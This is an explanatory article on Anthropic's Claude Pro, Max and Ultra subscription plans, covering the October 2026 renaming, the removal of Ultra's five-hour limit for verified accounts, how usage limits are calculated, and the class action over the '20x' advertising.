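# Claude's Max and Ultra plans: the October 2026 renaming and the removal of Ultra's five-hour limit

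## Claude's paid plans and the two limits on their use

Claude is an AI assistant from the American company Anthropic. It runs on a large language model, a computer program that has learned from vast amounts of text to read and write language. People use it to answer questions, draft documents, analyse data and write software. They can reach it through a web browser or through apps for desktop computers and phones, according to Anthropic's *What is Claude?*

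Individuals can use Claude for free within fairly tight limits, or subscribe to one of three paid plans, Pro, Max and Ultra. Most of these plans cap use over both any five-hour period and the week. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic gave Max and Ultra their current names and announced that it would remove Ultra's five-hour cap for verified accounts. *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026) described the removal for readers in Taiwan.

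### Subscriptions and the API

Anthropic sells Claude by subscription and through an API (application programming interface). Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee to use Claude in Anthropic's own apps, up to the limits of their plan. Developers use the API to send text to Claude from their own software and receive text back, and they pay for the amount of text Claude processes.

The unit for measuring that text is the token, which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Anthropic's *Tokens*, a lesson for new users, gives the example "The tokenizer rocks.", which splits into five tokens because the model handles "tokenizer" as two pieces and the full stop as one. As a rule of thumb for English, Anthropic's *Glossary* gives about 3.5 characters to a token, while its *Pricing* gives about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Anthropic estimates that an average web page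 is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF about 125,000.

API prices are per million tokens, and output (the text Claude writes) costs more than input (the text it reads). Anthropic's example is a one-hour coding session in which the model Claude Opus 5 reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. The input costs $0.25 at $5 per million, the output costs $0.375 at $25 per million, and running time costs $0.08, for a total of about $0.70. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists rates of $8 for input and $40 for output for Claude Fable 5.2, a more expensive model, so the same tokens would cost $1.00 before any charge for running time.

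Anthropic doesn't bill subscribers this way for the use their plan includes, but it still counts their tokens, because the count determines how soon they reach a limit.

Anthropic bills subscriptions and API use separately. According to its help article on the Pro plan, a Pro subscription includes no API use. A subscriber who wants some has to set up an API account and pay for it there. Max and Ultra include a monthly sum for API use, but subscribers cannot spend it in the Claude apps.

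### The plans in order

The individual plans, from smallest to largest, are Free, Pro, Max and Ultra. Pro costs $20 a month, Max $100 and Ultra $200, before tax. Each paid plan has the features of the one below it and allows more use. Anthropic also sells Team and Enterprise plans to organisations, which have separate rules.

Claude Code and the Fable models come up often in comparisons of the plans. Claude Code is a tool that carries out programming tasks inside a programmer's terminal (the window for typed commands) or code editor. The Fable models are a family of Anthropic's most capable models for technical work, and Fable 5.2 is the newest. They use up a plan's allowance faster than other Claude models do.

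The table draws on Anthropic's *Plans & pricing*, *Use Claude Code with your Pro, Max, or Ultra plan* and *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Usage credits are prepaid money that lets a subscriber keep using Claude past a plan limit at API prices. A verified account is an Ultra account that Anthropic's automatic fraud checks have cleared.

| Plan | Claude Code | Five-hour limit | Weekly limit | Fable models |
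|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No | Yes | Yes | Not available |
| Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with usage credits |
| Max | Yes | Yes | Yes | Included, up to half the weekly limit |
| Ultra | Yes | None on verified accounts; a temporary one on others | Yes | Included, up to half the weekly limit |

Max subscribers can use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable. After that, they can use the rest of the limit on other models, but can continue using Fable only by paying with usage credits.

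Programmers who have both a subscription and an API account can run up API charges by accident. If a computer's settings contain an API key (the password that identifies an API customer) under the name that Claude Code checks, Claude Code uses the key, and Anthropic charges the API account even if the subscription has allowance left.

### The five-hour limit

Anthropic's Help Center article on usage and length limits describes the five-hour limit, which caps how much a person can use Claude within a five-hour period. The period starts with the subscriber's first message. All use from then on counts toward the limit, which resets in full five hours after that message.

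If a Pro subscriber sends her first message at 9:00, the five-hour period ends at 14:00. She has to wait two and a half hours if she reaches the limit at 11:30, but only ten minutes if she reaches it at 13:50. At 14:00 she gets her whole five-hour allowance back, however much of it she used. The next period starts with her next message, so if she sends that at 16:00, the period runs until 21:00.

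Many guides wrongly describe the five-hour limit as a rolling window. FuelGauge's *Claude's 5-Hour Session Window Explained*, for example, says that Claude continuously adds up all the tokens from the past five hours and compares the total with the plan's cap. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*, also calls the reset "rolling", although he correctly states in the same table cell that the window starts at the first message.

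Suppose a subscriber asks one short question at 9:00 and does all of his heavy work between 13:00 and 14:00. In a rolling window, that work would count against his limit until the early evening. Under Anthropic's rule, it stops counting at 14:00. Even a short early message therefore brings the reset forward.

Subscribers can follow the five-hour limit on the usage page of Claude's settings. A bar with the label "Current session" shows how much of the allowance they have used and how much time remains. ("Session limit" is Anthropic's other name for the five-hour limit.)

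A subscriber who reaches the limit normally has to wait for the reset, unless they have turned on usage credits or move to a larger plan, whose limits apply immediately. Anthropic is gradually introducing a small exception for Claude Code, which may continue briefly to finish its current step if the subscriber reaches the limit partway through a response. Anthropic allows this once per weekly period on Pro and at every five-hour limit on Max, and the extra work counts toward the weekly limit. The exception does not cover new messages sent after the limit is reached.

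### The weekly limit

The weekly limit caps use across all Claude models over seven days. Anthropic assigns each account a fixed day and time for the reset, and nothing the subscriber does changes it, including when they subscribe or send their first message of the week. The usage page shows the next reset beside a second progress bar. Max and Ultra subscribers also see a bar for Fable.

Anthropic says that subscribers receive their full weekly allowance in each cycle. By that wording, someone who joins two days before their assigned reset gets a full allowance for those two days and another after the reset. A subscriber who puts off heavy work until just before the reset cannot make the reset come earlier.

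The same work counts toward both the five-hour and weekly limits. When a five-hour period ends, only the five-hour allowance refills.

Two imaginary Pro subscribers illustrate the difference between the limits. On a Monday morning, a programmer asks Claude Code to reorganise a large project. She starts at 9:00 and has used up her five-hour allowance by 11:00, though most of her weekly allowance remains. She waits until 14:00, when the five-hour allowance resets, and carries on. A translator works with Claude at a moderate pace for several hours every day and never reaches the five-hour limit. By Saturday evening he has used his whole weekly allowance, which resets on Tuesday at 8:00. Waiting five hours does not help him, so he cannot use Claude until Tuesday unless he pays for usage credits or moves to a larger plan.

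Usage credits would let either of them continue, but the limits would still reset at the same times, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. Some subscribers also have a limit reset, which they can use once to refill a five-hour or weekly allowance early.

A warning about the length of a conversation comes from the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, rather than from the usage limits. On paid plans, the context window reaches a million tokens for the newest models. A user who reaches this length limit can start a new conversation immediately, but doing so does not get around the usage limits, which cover all of a user's conversations together.

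### One allowance for every Claude product

Use of Claude on the web, in the desktop and mobile apps, and in Claude Code, including inside a code editor, all counts toward the same limits. A subscriber who programs heavily with Claude in the morning therefore has less usage left for the chat app that afternoon and for the rest of the week.

In one temporary exception, Anthropic raised the weekly limit by 50% from 13 May 2026 for Claude Code alone, according to its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). The weekly limits for chat and all the five-hour limits did not change. Anthropic extended the offer several times, and the last extension that Vonk records ran to 31 August.

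Anthropic publishes ratios between the plans' allowances but no fixed number of messages or tokens. On its price list, Max gives five times Pro's use and Ultra ten times Pro's weekly use, while Pro gives "more usage than Free". These ratios depend on the size of the Pro allowance, which Anthropic does not state. Progress bars on the usage page show subscribers what share of their own allowance they have used, but not how many tokens a full bar represents.

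The work a message requires varies greatly with its length, the model and the task, so Anthropic's *Usage limit best practices* lists such factors instead of giving a number. Anthropic did give estimates in May 2025, when it told buyers of the $100 plan that an average user could send about 225 chat messages every five hours, or between 50 and 200 prompts to Claude Code. The Claude Code range was so wide that it was little help in planning a programmer's day, but even a rough figure gave newcomers some idea of scale. Someone who has never used Pro cannot tell from the price list whether five times Pro is a lot.

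Anthropic can also change the underlying amount without changing the ratios. It reserves the right to adjust limits to manage capacity and does not guarantee uninterrupted service.

### Bursts and totals

The two limits address different problems for a provider. The computers that run Claude can do only so much work at once, so they could run short of capacity if a large share of subscribers started heavy tasks at the same time, even if nobody used very much over the whole week. The five-hour limit restricts how much one account can use in a short period, so a very large job has to be spread over more of the day.

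A change from March 2026 fits this reading. Anthropic made the five-hour allowance run down faster for Free, Pro and Max users on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, but left the weekly limits alone. PiunikaWeb (2026) took these details from posts by Thariq, an Anthropic employee, who said about 7% of users would newly run into limits. Subscribers could avoid the faster rate by working at other hours, which is what a company short of capacity at busy times would want.

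A five-hour limit does much less to restrain total use. A week's 168 hours contain 33 complete five-hour periods, so with no other cap, a person who ran Claude day and night could use 33 allowances in a week. Someone who used it only on weekday mornings would use five at most, for the same price. Anthropic had such round-the-clock use in mind when it announced the weekly limit in 2025, as well as the sharing and reselling of accounts, according to a copy of its email to subscribers, *Claude Code weekly rate limits*.

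The weekly limit caps a subscriber's total use for the week, no matter when they work. It doesn't limit bursts, so an account with only a weekly limit can use its whole allowance in one long sitting. Verified Ultra accounts no longer have a five-hour limit, so their holders can keep working until the weekly allowance runs out.

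## What Anthropic changed on 30 October 2026

Anthropic announced the change in a post from its Claude account on X. It renamed Max 5x to Max and Max 20x to Ultra, and began removing Ultra's five-hour limit. The monthly prices of $100 and $200 and the weekly limits did not change. Digital Matters' *Claude Max 20x Is Now Ultra* (2026) quotes both the post and an email that Anthropic sent to Max 20x subscribers.

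### The new names and the old prices

Anthropic moved existing subscribers to the new names automatically and told Max 20x subscribers that their billing dates and features would stay the same. *Claude宣布取消5小时限制！首批Ultra用户已“解封”* (梦瑶, 2026) pointed out that Max 5x subscribers got little more than a shorter name.

"Max" used to cover both of the larger plans, so older advice about "the Max plan" may refer to the $200 plan that is now called Ultra. At the end of November, the button for buying Ultra on Anthropic's price list still led to a link containing the old name, "max_20x", but it is the correct link for Ultra.

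The $100 and $200 prices apply to subscriptions bought on the web, and app stores may charge different prices. Anthropic sells both plans only by the month, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* and IT之家's *Anthropic Claude Max 20x 订阅更名 Ultra，已验证账户无五小时限制* (2026). Pro is also sold yearly for $200, or about $17 a month, so a year of Pro costs as much as one month of Ultra. Some news reports give Pro's price as $17 without mentioning that this rate requires paying for a year in advance.

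### Removing the limit in stages

Anthropic began removing Ultra's five-hour limit for "most existing subscribers" on the day of the announcement, and its email described the removal as happening "in stages". Newer accounts keep a temporary limit until Anthropic verifies them, and Anthropic emails subscribers when it lifts the limit, as EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) also reported.

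Two people paying $200 for Ultra could therefore have different limits on 31 October. The word "most" also means that some existing Max 20x subscribers kept the five-hour limit on the first day.

In the email, Anthropic said that more of Claude's work now runs in the background for hours, and that "a 5-hour limit shouldn't stop it partway". Subscribers can give Claude a report, a spreadsheet or a programming task and do something else while it works. Someone chatting with Claude notices a limit at once, but someone who has left it with a long task may come back hours later to find it half done.

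Developers also often reached the five-hour limit in the middle of writing or debugging code, even on Anthropic's most expensive individual plan, according to 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026).

Anthropic had updated its price list and Help Center by the next day, but its release notes had no entry for the change.

### The plans before and after

The table shows each plan's allowances as multiples of Pro's.

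| Plan | Monthly price, before and after | Five-hour allowance before | Five-hour allowance now | Weekly allowance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| Max (formerly Max 5x) | $100 | 5× | 5× | 5× |
| Ultra (formerly Max 20x) | $200 | 20× | No limit on verified accounts | 10× |

Anthropic's Help Center listed the earlier five-hour allowances as 5 and 20 times Pro's "per session", meaning per five-hour period. The weekly figure for Max 20x, 10 times Pro's, comes from Anthropic's email. The "20x" in the old name therefore matched the five-hour allowance but not the weekly one.

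Free, Pro, Max and Team all keep the five-hour limit. According to Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?*, the five-hour allowance is 1.25 times Pro's for a Standard seat and 6.25 times Pro's for a Premium seat. A Premium seat costs $125 a month when the organisation pays monthly and allows more use in a five-hour period than Max does. Each Team member has their own limits, so colleagues cannot pool their allowances.

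Anthropic does not appear to have changed these terms in the following month. Its price list at the end of November had the same prices and multiples that Digital Matters recorded on 31 October, and the same monthly API credits of $100 for Max and $200 for Ultra. The Help Center articles on Pro, Max and Team still described a five-hour limit in November.

### How fast a week's allowance can run out

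The multiples show how many five-hour periods it takes to use up each plan's weekly allowance, whatever the size of Pro's allowances.

Let *w* be the number of full five-hour allowances in a Pro weekly allowance. A Pro subscriber who uses everything in each period then runs out for the week after *w* periods. The same is true on Max, because both of its allowances are five times Pro's:

5*w* ÷ 5 = *w* periods

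Max 20x had 20 times Pro's five-hour allowance but only 10 times its weekly allowance, so its subscribers needed half as many periods:

10*w* ÷ 20 = *w*/2 periods

Suppose *w* is 8. A Max 20x subscriber's weekly allowance would then have equalled four five-hour allowances. The first was available as soon as the subscriber sent a message, and the others became available five, ten and fifteen hours later. The weekly allowance therefore had to last at least 15 hours, however fast Claude worked.

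The next table gives the results for each plan if *w* is 8. The amounts are in Pro five-hour allowances.

| Plan | Allowance per five-hour period | Allowance per week | Full periods needed to use up the week | Shortest time to use up the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 1 | 8 | 8 | 35 hours |
| Max, before and after | 5 | 40 | 8 | 35 hours |
| Max 20x | 20 | 80 | 4 | 15 hours |
| Ultra, verified account | No limit | 80 | Not applicable | No minimum |

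A verified Ultra account has the same 80 units per week that Max 20x had. How long the units last depends only on how fast Claude works and how many tasks it runs at once.

The 15 hours run from the first message, even if heavy work starts later. A Max 20x subscriber could send a short message at 5:00, use the first allowance just before 10:00, and use the others from 10:00, 15:00 and 20:00. Nearly all of the week's work then fell within a little over ten hours.

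### What measurements suggest

In *Claude Max $100 vs $200*, the developer Dobrushskiy measured the number of five-hour allowances in a week, using records from a program that assigns work to Claude Code and checks the account's usage about once a minute. The records cover late February and early March 2026, when Dobrushskiy switched from Max 5x to Max 20x.

Each record gave the percentage used of both the five-hour and the weekly allowance. Dobrushskiy added up every rise in the five-hour percentage and compared the total with the weekly percentage. On Max 5x, using one full five-hour allowance used 8.2% of the weekly allowance, so the weekly allowance equalled about 12.2 five-hour allowances. A second, shorter set of Max 5x records gave 11.2. On Max 20x, the share was 15.1%, so the weekly allowance equalled about 6.6 five-hour allowances.

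If Max 20x had exactly 20 times Pro's five-hour allowance and 10 times its weekly allowance, its figure would be half that of Max 5x, or about 6.1. The measured figure of 6.6 is close to that, given that the Max 20x records cover less than two days. Nearly all of the work used Claude's Opus models, and ordinary chat might give different results.

Anthropic has since changed both limits for Claude Code. In May 2026 it doubled the five-hour allowances on Pro and Max, as announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. It also stopped counting usage at a faster rate during busy weekday hours, as it had since March. Doubling the five-hour allowance halves the number of full allowances that fit within the weekly limit. From 14 September, Anthropic permanently raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 25%, according to Saini's *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits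 by 25% for paid plans* (2026).

These changes allow a rough estimate for October, assuming that the 25% applied to the weekly limit as it stood before the temporary summer increase and that nothing else changed:

- Max 5x: 12.2 ÷ 2 × 1.25 ≈ 7.6 periods
- Max 20x: 6.6 ÷ 2 × 1.25 ≈ 4.1 periods

The example figures of eight and four periods are therefore about right for Claude Code just before the announcement. If the true figure for Max 20x was slightly above four, the subscriber had to wait for a fifth period to use the remainder, so the shortest possible time was 20 hours instead of 15.

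### Which work the limit used to interrupt

The old five-hour limit was on use, so a task could always run for longer than five hours if it used little enough. Several reports describe it instead as a limit on time. EconoTimes calls it a "time-based restriction", and Digital Matters writes that tasks on Ultra can now run "past the old five-hour mark".

With *w* at 8, each five-hour allowance on Max 20x was a quarter of the weekly allowance. A background task that used 3% of the weekly allowance per hour used 15% in five hours, below the 25% limit, so it could run until the weekly allowance ran out after about 33 hours. A task that used 10% per hour reached the five-hour limit after two and a half hours.

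A single task running at a steady pace benefits from the removal of the five-hour limit only if it uses more than 5% of the weekly allowance per hour, which would exhaust that allowance in less than 20 hours. At exactly 5% per hour, a task used all of its five-hour allowance in each period but never exceeded it. Anthropic's stated reason therefore applies to heavy background work, or to several tasks that together use as much, but not to every task that runs for hours.

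Suppose a programmer starts a job at 9:00 that uses 10% of her weekly allowance per hour for four hours. On Max 20x, she would have reached the five-hour limit at 11:30, waited until 14:00 and finished at 15:30. On a verified Ultra account, she would finish at 13:00. Either way, she would have 60% of her weekly allowance left.

If she keeps Claude working at that rate all day, she uses up her weekly allowance sooner on the new plan. On Max 20x, she had to stop from 11:30 to 14:00 and again from 16:30 to 19:00, and at 19:00 she still had half of her weekly allowance. On a verified Ultra account, she can work without a break, but she has none left at 19:00. If her weekly limit reset at 9:00 that morning, the next reset is six days and 14 hours away.

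## What "20x" meant and whether it misled buyers

When Anthropic launched the Max plans in April 2025, the $200 plan had only a five-hour limit. Anthropic set it at 20 times Pro's and called the plan Max 20x. Every subscriber's week contains the same number of five-hour periods, so the most a Max 20x subscriber could use in a week was also 20 times the most a Pro subscriber could. It made no practical difference whether a buyer took "20x" to mean a five-hour allowance or a weekly total.

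That changed in August 2025, when Anthropic added a weekly limit of much less than 20 times Pro's but kept the name Max 20x.

Mike Overell, who leads product for Claude subscriptions, explained the mismatch in a post on 30 October 2026, the day of the renaming. He apologised and wrote that Anthropic had set the weekly limit at 10 times Pro's, but that some new users had assumed "20x" applied to both limits.

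The misunderstanding mattered most to people moving up from Max 5x, who paid another $100 a month. If they read the names as weekly totals, they expected their weekly allowance to rise from 5 times Pro's to 20 times, but by Overell's figure it rose to only 10 times.

### The hours Anthropic gave in July 2025

Anthropic had given a different impression of the weekly limits when it announced them. On or around 28 July 2025 it emailed subscribers an estimate of how many hours a week they could use Claude Code with the models Sonnet 4 and the more expensive Opus 4. Each subscriber received only the figures for their own plan. The estimates appear together in *Kahn v Anthropic PBC Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit over the advertising of the Max plans.

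| Plan | Sonnet 4, hours per week | Multiple of Pro's Sonnet hours | Opus 4, hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 40–80 | 1× | No estimate |
| Max 5x | 140–280 | 3.5× | 15–35 |
| Max 20x | 240–480 | 6× | 24–40 |

By these estimates, Max 20x gave 6 times Pro's weekly use, compared with the 10 times that Overell described. Both could be right, because the amount of use in an hour of work varies. Anthropic said in the emails that the hours would depend on the size of the codebase (the code Claude is working on) and on settings such as auto-accept, which lets Claude make changes without asking each time. Subscribers could also run several copies of Claude Code at once. The Max 20x estimate is more than the 168 hours in a week, so it only makes sense if Anthropic added up the hours of all the copies.

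People with large projects have more reason to buy a large plan, and they probably use more tokens per hour. If the typical Max 20x subscriber used tokens about 1.7 times as fast as the typical Pro subscriber (10 ÷ 6), ten Pro allowances would last only six times as long as one. The same calculation for Max 5x gives about 1.4 (5 ÷ 3.5), and both figures are plausible.

The Opus hours may explain part of the gap too. Anthropic told Max 20x subscribers to expect 240 to 480 hours of Sonnet "and" 24 to 40 hours of Opus. If that meant both in the same week, the Sonnet hours alone understate the allowance. Opus 4 cost five times as much as Sonnet 4 through the API. Counting each Opus hour as five Sonnet hours gives:

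- Pro: 40 to 80 hours
- Max 5x: 215 to 455 hours, or 5.4 to 5.7 times Pro's
- Max 20x: 360 to 680 hours, or 8.5 to 9 times Pro's

These multiples are much closer to 5 and 10. But Anthropic hasn't confirmed either of the assumptions behind the calculation, which are that "and" should be read that way and that the limits followed API prices.

Dobrushskiy's records, which gave 6.6 five-hour allowances a week on Max 20x and 12.2 on Max 5x, allow a comparison that doesn't depend on hours. If a five-hour allowance on Max 20x was four times as large as one on Max 5x, as Anthropic stated, then the weekly allowance was about 2.2 times as large (4 × 6.6 ÷ 12.2). That is closer to the ratio of 2 implied by Overell's figure than to the 1.7 implied by the Sonnet hours. The records contain no Pro data, so they cannot confirm that Max 20x gave 10 times Pro's allowance.

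Other subscribers noticed the same thing with less careful measurements. Kahn's complaint quotes one who calculated from personal usage data that moving from Max 5x to Max 20x had multiplied the weekly allowance by 1.4 to 2.5. Another had used half of the weekly Max 20x allowance in under 36 hours.

Max 20x did not give 20 times Pro's use over a week, whether the true multiple was 6 or 10. Which of those figures is correct affects how much buyers might have lost.

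### What buyers saw before they paid

*Kahn v Anthropic PBC Complaint* shows, in pictures and descriptions, how Anthropic sold the plans in June 2026, ten months after the weekly limit began. The plan comparison page read "Choose 5x or 20x more usage than Pro." The checkout page repeated the multiples and showed "Save 50%" beside Max 20x.

In a note at the bottom of the comparison page, Anthropic wrote "Usage limits apply" and added that it could change its prices and plans. To find out which limits applied, a buyer had to follow a link from the note to an article of usage tips, and then a second link to an article on the Max plan, but could subscribe without opening either. There Anthropic gave the multiples "per session", without defining "session", and explained that weekly limits reset after seven days.

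The next table follows Anthropic's wording over time.

| Date | Where | How Anthropic described the amount of use | Weekly multiple of Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Information for buyers of the $100 plan | About 225 messages every five hours | No weekly limit yet |
| July 2025 | Emails to subscribers | Hours of Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 per week | Could be worked out only by comparing emails for different plans |
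| June 2026 | Comparison page and checkout | "5x" or "20x" more usage than Pro | None |
| June 2026 | Help article on the Max plan | 5 or 20 times Pro's use per session | None |
| November 2026 | Price list | Max has five times Pro's use, Ultra ten times Pro's weekly use | 10× for Ultra |

The sales pages of June 2026 left out the five-hour period, although by then buyers had more need to know about it.

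"Save 50%" made the problem worse. The saving was real for the five-hour allowance, where Max 20x gave four times as much as Max 5x for twice the price. By Overell's figure, there was no saving on weekly use, because $200 bought 10 Pro allowances and $100 bought 5. That is $20 each on both plans, the same as Pro's monthly price. Kahn's lawyers used the July 2025 hours instead and calculated that an hour of Sonnet 4 cost $0.09 to $0.19 on Max 20x, $0.08 to $0.16 on Max 5x and $0.05 to $0.11 on Pro, which made Max 20x the worst value of the three on that measure.

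### The class action

Karl Kahn, a subscriber in Washington, D.C., sued Anthropic on 14 June 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's consumer terms require subscribers to bring disputes in San Francisco. Kahn had bought Pro in June 2025, Max 5x in January 2026 and Max 20x that April. Within weeks of the last upgrade, he was reaching the weekly limit. He found that one fully used five-hour period could take up 15% of his weekly allowance, almost exactly the share Dobrushskiy measured.

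Kahn asked for damages, restitution (the return of money paid), lawyers' fees and a court order against the advertising. He proposed to represent everyone in the United States who had bought either Max plan on Anthropic's website or through its desktop app since 9 April 2025. That definition would exclude people who subscribed through a phone's app store. Anthropic declined to comment at the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*.

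Some coverage, such as Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms*, describes a new class action filed on 8 September. This appears to be the expanded complaint in the same case, which added a second plaintiff, Solomon Smith, who had upgraded to Max 5x.

Anthropic twice asked the court to dismiss the case. It first argued that its terms clearly referred to extra use per session and would not have misled a reasonable consumer, as Mealey's reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Later in September it called the suit a "failed effort to accuse Anthropic of deception", according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

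On 6 November 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the advertising "plausibly misleading" and let the case go ahead in part (*Order on Motion to Dismiss*). He reasoned that because customers pay by the month, they could plausibly take "20x more usage than Pro" to mean 20 times as much per month.

Anthropic had pointed out that its website disclosed both the weekly and the per-session limits, and that an asterisk after "more usage" on one of the main sales pages led to a qualifying statement. Tse was not persuaded, noting that the per-session explanation was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*).

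The outcome differed from claim to claim. This table combines the order with Constantin's account of it.

| Claim | Result on 6 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consumers Legal Remedies Act (a California law against deceptive sales practices), Smith | Continues |
| The same act, Kahn | Dismissed for now |
| Negligent misrepresentation (carelessly making a false statement that others rely on) | Continues |
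| Breach of contract | Continues |
| California's unfair competition and false advertising laws | Dismissed for now |
| Unfairly tightening limits during a billing period | Rejected |

Tse allowed the plaintiffs to amend the claims he dismissed. Kahn's claim under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act failed because he hadn't given enough detail to show that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. Many people buy the larger plans for programming work, and they could have the same problem under that act even if the court finds that the advertising misled them.

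Tse did not find that Anthropic deceived anyone. At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so he used their multiples of 3.5 and 6. He then asked whether a significant portion of consumers, acting reasonably, could be misled. Courts seldom dismiss cases on that question so early, but Mondaq's *Navigating Ambiguity in Consumer Protection Law* describes an exception, a suit by a customer of Apple's iCloud+ storage service. A court dismissed it for good, and an appeals court agreed. Tse cited the same case for the test he applied.

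Kahn and Smith still have to prove their claims and persuade the court to let them represent other subscribers. They hope to represent thousands, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic因Claude Max“5倍20倍用量”宣传被诉 美国法院裁定需应诉* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report.

### How each side can read the promise

Anthropic can say that the name was accurate, because Max 20x had 20 times Pro's five-hour allowance from its launch until the renaming. That allowance was worth paying for. A programmer who does most of her work on two days a week, for example, needs a high limit on those days. Anthropic had told customers that limits applied and that plans could change, and it announced the weekly limit by email a month before it took effect. Anyone who disliked the new terms could cancel their monthly plan.

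Tse's rejection of the claim about tightening limits gives this argument some support. But the right to add a weekly limit doesn't necessarily include the right to keep advertising "20x more usage" without mentioning that limit. Kahn bought both of his Max plans in 2026, when the weekly limit was already in place, so the sales pages he saw should have described the plan as it was then.

The case for the buyers rests on the ordinary meaning of "20x more usage". Someone comparing a $20 monthly plan with a $200 one wants to know how much more usage the extra $180 buys, and the phrase looks like the answer. The sales pages had no note beside it limiting the claim to a five-hour period. A buyer who looked for confirmation at checkout would have found "Save 50%", which supported the wrong reading.

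Overell's post also weakens Anthropic's argument to the court that confusion was unlikely to be widespread or reasonable. He acknowledged that some new users had been confused but did not say how many, and his apology does not settle whether their reading was reasonable.

People who bought Max 20x after August 2025 have the better argument. Even Anthropic's figure is half of what the sales pages appeared to promise for a month's use, and most buyers had no reason to look where the explanation was given.

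The case for Max 5x buyers is weaker. Anthropic says that plan gave five times Pro's use under both limits. If so, its name was accurate on either reading. The claim that it gave only 3.5 times assumes that the July 2025 hours measured the allowance. The plaintiffs' estimate for Opus shows how uncertain this is, because it relies on the five-times multiple that they say is false. Anthropic gave no Opus hours for Pro, so Kahn's lawyers assumed that Pro had one fifth of the Max 5x hours and concluded that Max 20x gave six to eight times Pro's use.

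The proposed class goes back to April 2025, but until the weekly limit arrived, Max 20x could give 20 times Pro's use over a week. People who bought before then would have to base their complaint on the months they paid for after the limit began.

### What the renaming fixes

New buyers of the $200 plan no longer see a number in its name, and the price list gives the weekly multiple. "20x" would be meaningless on a verified account, which has no five-hour allowance to compare with Pro's.

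Anthropic renamed the plans a week before Tse's ruling, and the claims that survived concern what it told buyers earlier. If the plaintiffs win, the renaming may reduce the need for a court order against the "20x" wording, but they could still seek money for the period when Anthropic used it.

The dispute over Max 5x also applies to the current plan, because Anthropic still advertises Max as having five times Pro's usage. Subscribers cannot check this from their usage page. If the lawsuit reaches discovery, the plaintiffs can ask Anthropic for each plan's weekly allowance, which would show whether 3.5 or 5 is the correct multiple.

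## Choosing between Pro, Max, Ultra and rival plans

Max and Ultra cost no less than Pro per unit of weekly use. The table divides each plan's monthly price by the number of Pro weekly allowances it includes. Both figures come from Anthropic's price list.

| Plan | Price per month | Pro weekly allowances | Price of one allowance, held for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, paid yearly | $16.67 | 1 | $16.67 |
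| Pro, paid monthly | $20 | 1 | $20 |
| Max | $100 | 5 | $20 |
| Ultra | $200 | 10 | $20 |

The weekly limit resets about 4.3 times a month, so $20 a month works out at about $4.60 for each week's allowance.

The larger plans give no discount for size, so it makes little sense to buy one for usage you might not need. Someone who needs two Pro weekly allowances has to buy five with Max, so they pay $50 a month for each one they use. The choice depends on how much usage a person needs, how much of their work comes in short bursts, and whether they want the extras.

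If Max gives only 3.5 times Pro's weekly use, as the plaintiffs in Kahn's lawsuit allege, an allowance on Max costs about $29.

### Estimating how much use a person needs

The best guide is a trial:

1. Subscribe to Pro for a month and use Claude for the intended work. Check the usage page just before each weekly reset.
2. If the weekly allowance runs out early, estimate how much would have been enough.
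3. Note how often the five-hour limit interrupts the work, and for how long.
4. Add up the likely monthly spending on Fable and on the API.
5. Choose the smallest plan that covers the weekly need. Pay for a larger one only if fewer interruptions or the extras are worth the difference.

For the second step, a simple formula is enough:

Pro weekly allowances needed = allowances in the current plan × working days in the week ÷ working days the allowance lasted

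The table applies it to someone who works five days a week, starting just after the weekly reset.

| Current plan | Allowance lasted | Pro weekly allowances needed | Smallest plan that covers this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 3 days | 1.7 | Max |
| Pro | 1 day | 5 | Max, with nothing to spare |
| Max | 3 days | 8.3 | Ultra |
| Max | 2 days | 12.5 | None |
| Ultra | 3 days | 16.7 | None |

The estimate can be too low. People who know they are close to a limit often save Claude for important tasks, and they use it more freely on a larger plan. A trial on Pro also leaves out Fable, which uses up the weekly allowance quickly on Max and Ultra.

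### Fable and priority access

Few people need a larger plan for its features, because Pro already includes Claude Code, Claude in Chrome and Claude for Microsoft 365. The main differences are in Fable and the API credits.

Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable. That half equals 2.5 times Pro's weekly allowance on Max and 5 times on Ultra. Fable use counts toward the weekly limit, and Anthropic tells subscribers that "you can never use more than your weekly limit".

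Pro subscribers now need usage credits for Fable. Until 19 July 2026, they could use half of their weekly limit on Fable 5 at no extra cost. When Anthropic ended that offer, it gave each of them $100 in one-time credits, which expired on 17 September, according to its *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*.

Max costs $80 a month more than Pro. In the earlier example, a one-hour coding session with Fable 5.2 cost $1.00 in credits, so $80 would buy 80 sessions, or about four every working day. Someone who wants Max only for Fable, and uses it less than that, would spend less by staying on Pro and buying credits. They could also keep their Pro allowance for other models.

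Anthropic temporarily gave subscribers on eligible paid plans extra Fable use after it launched Fable 5.2. A trial during that offer makes a plan look more generous than it normally is.

Priority access is a weak reason to upgrade from Pro to Max. The price list shows "Priority access at high traffic times" as an addition on Max, but Anthropic's help article on Pro lists the same benefit. Neither explains how much difference it makes.

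### What the monthly API credits pay for

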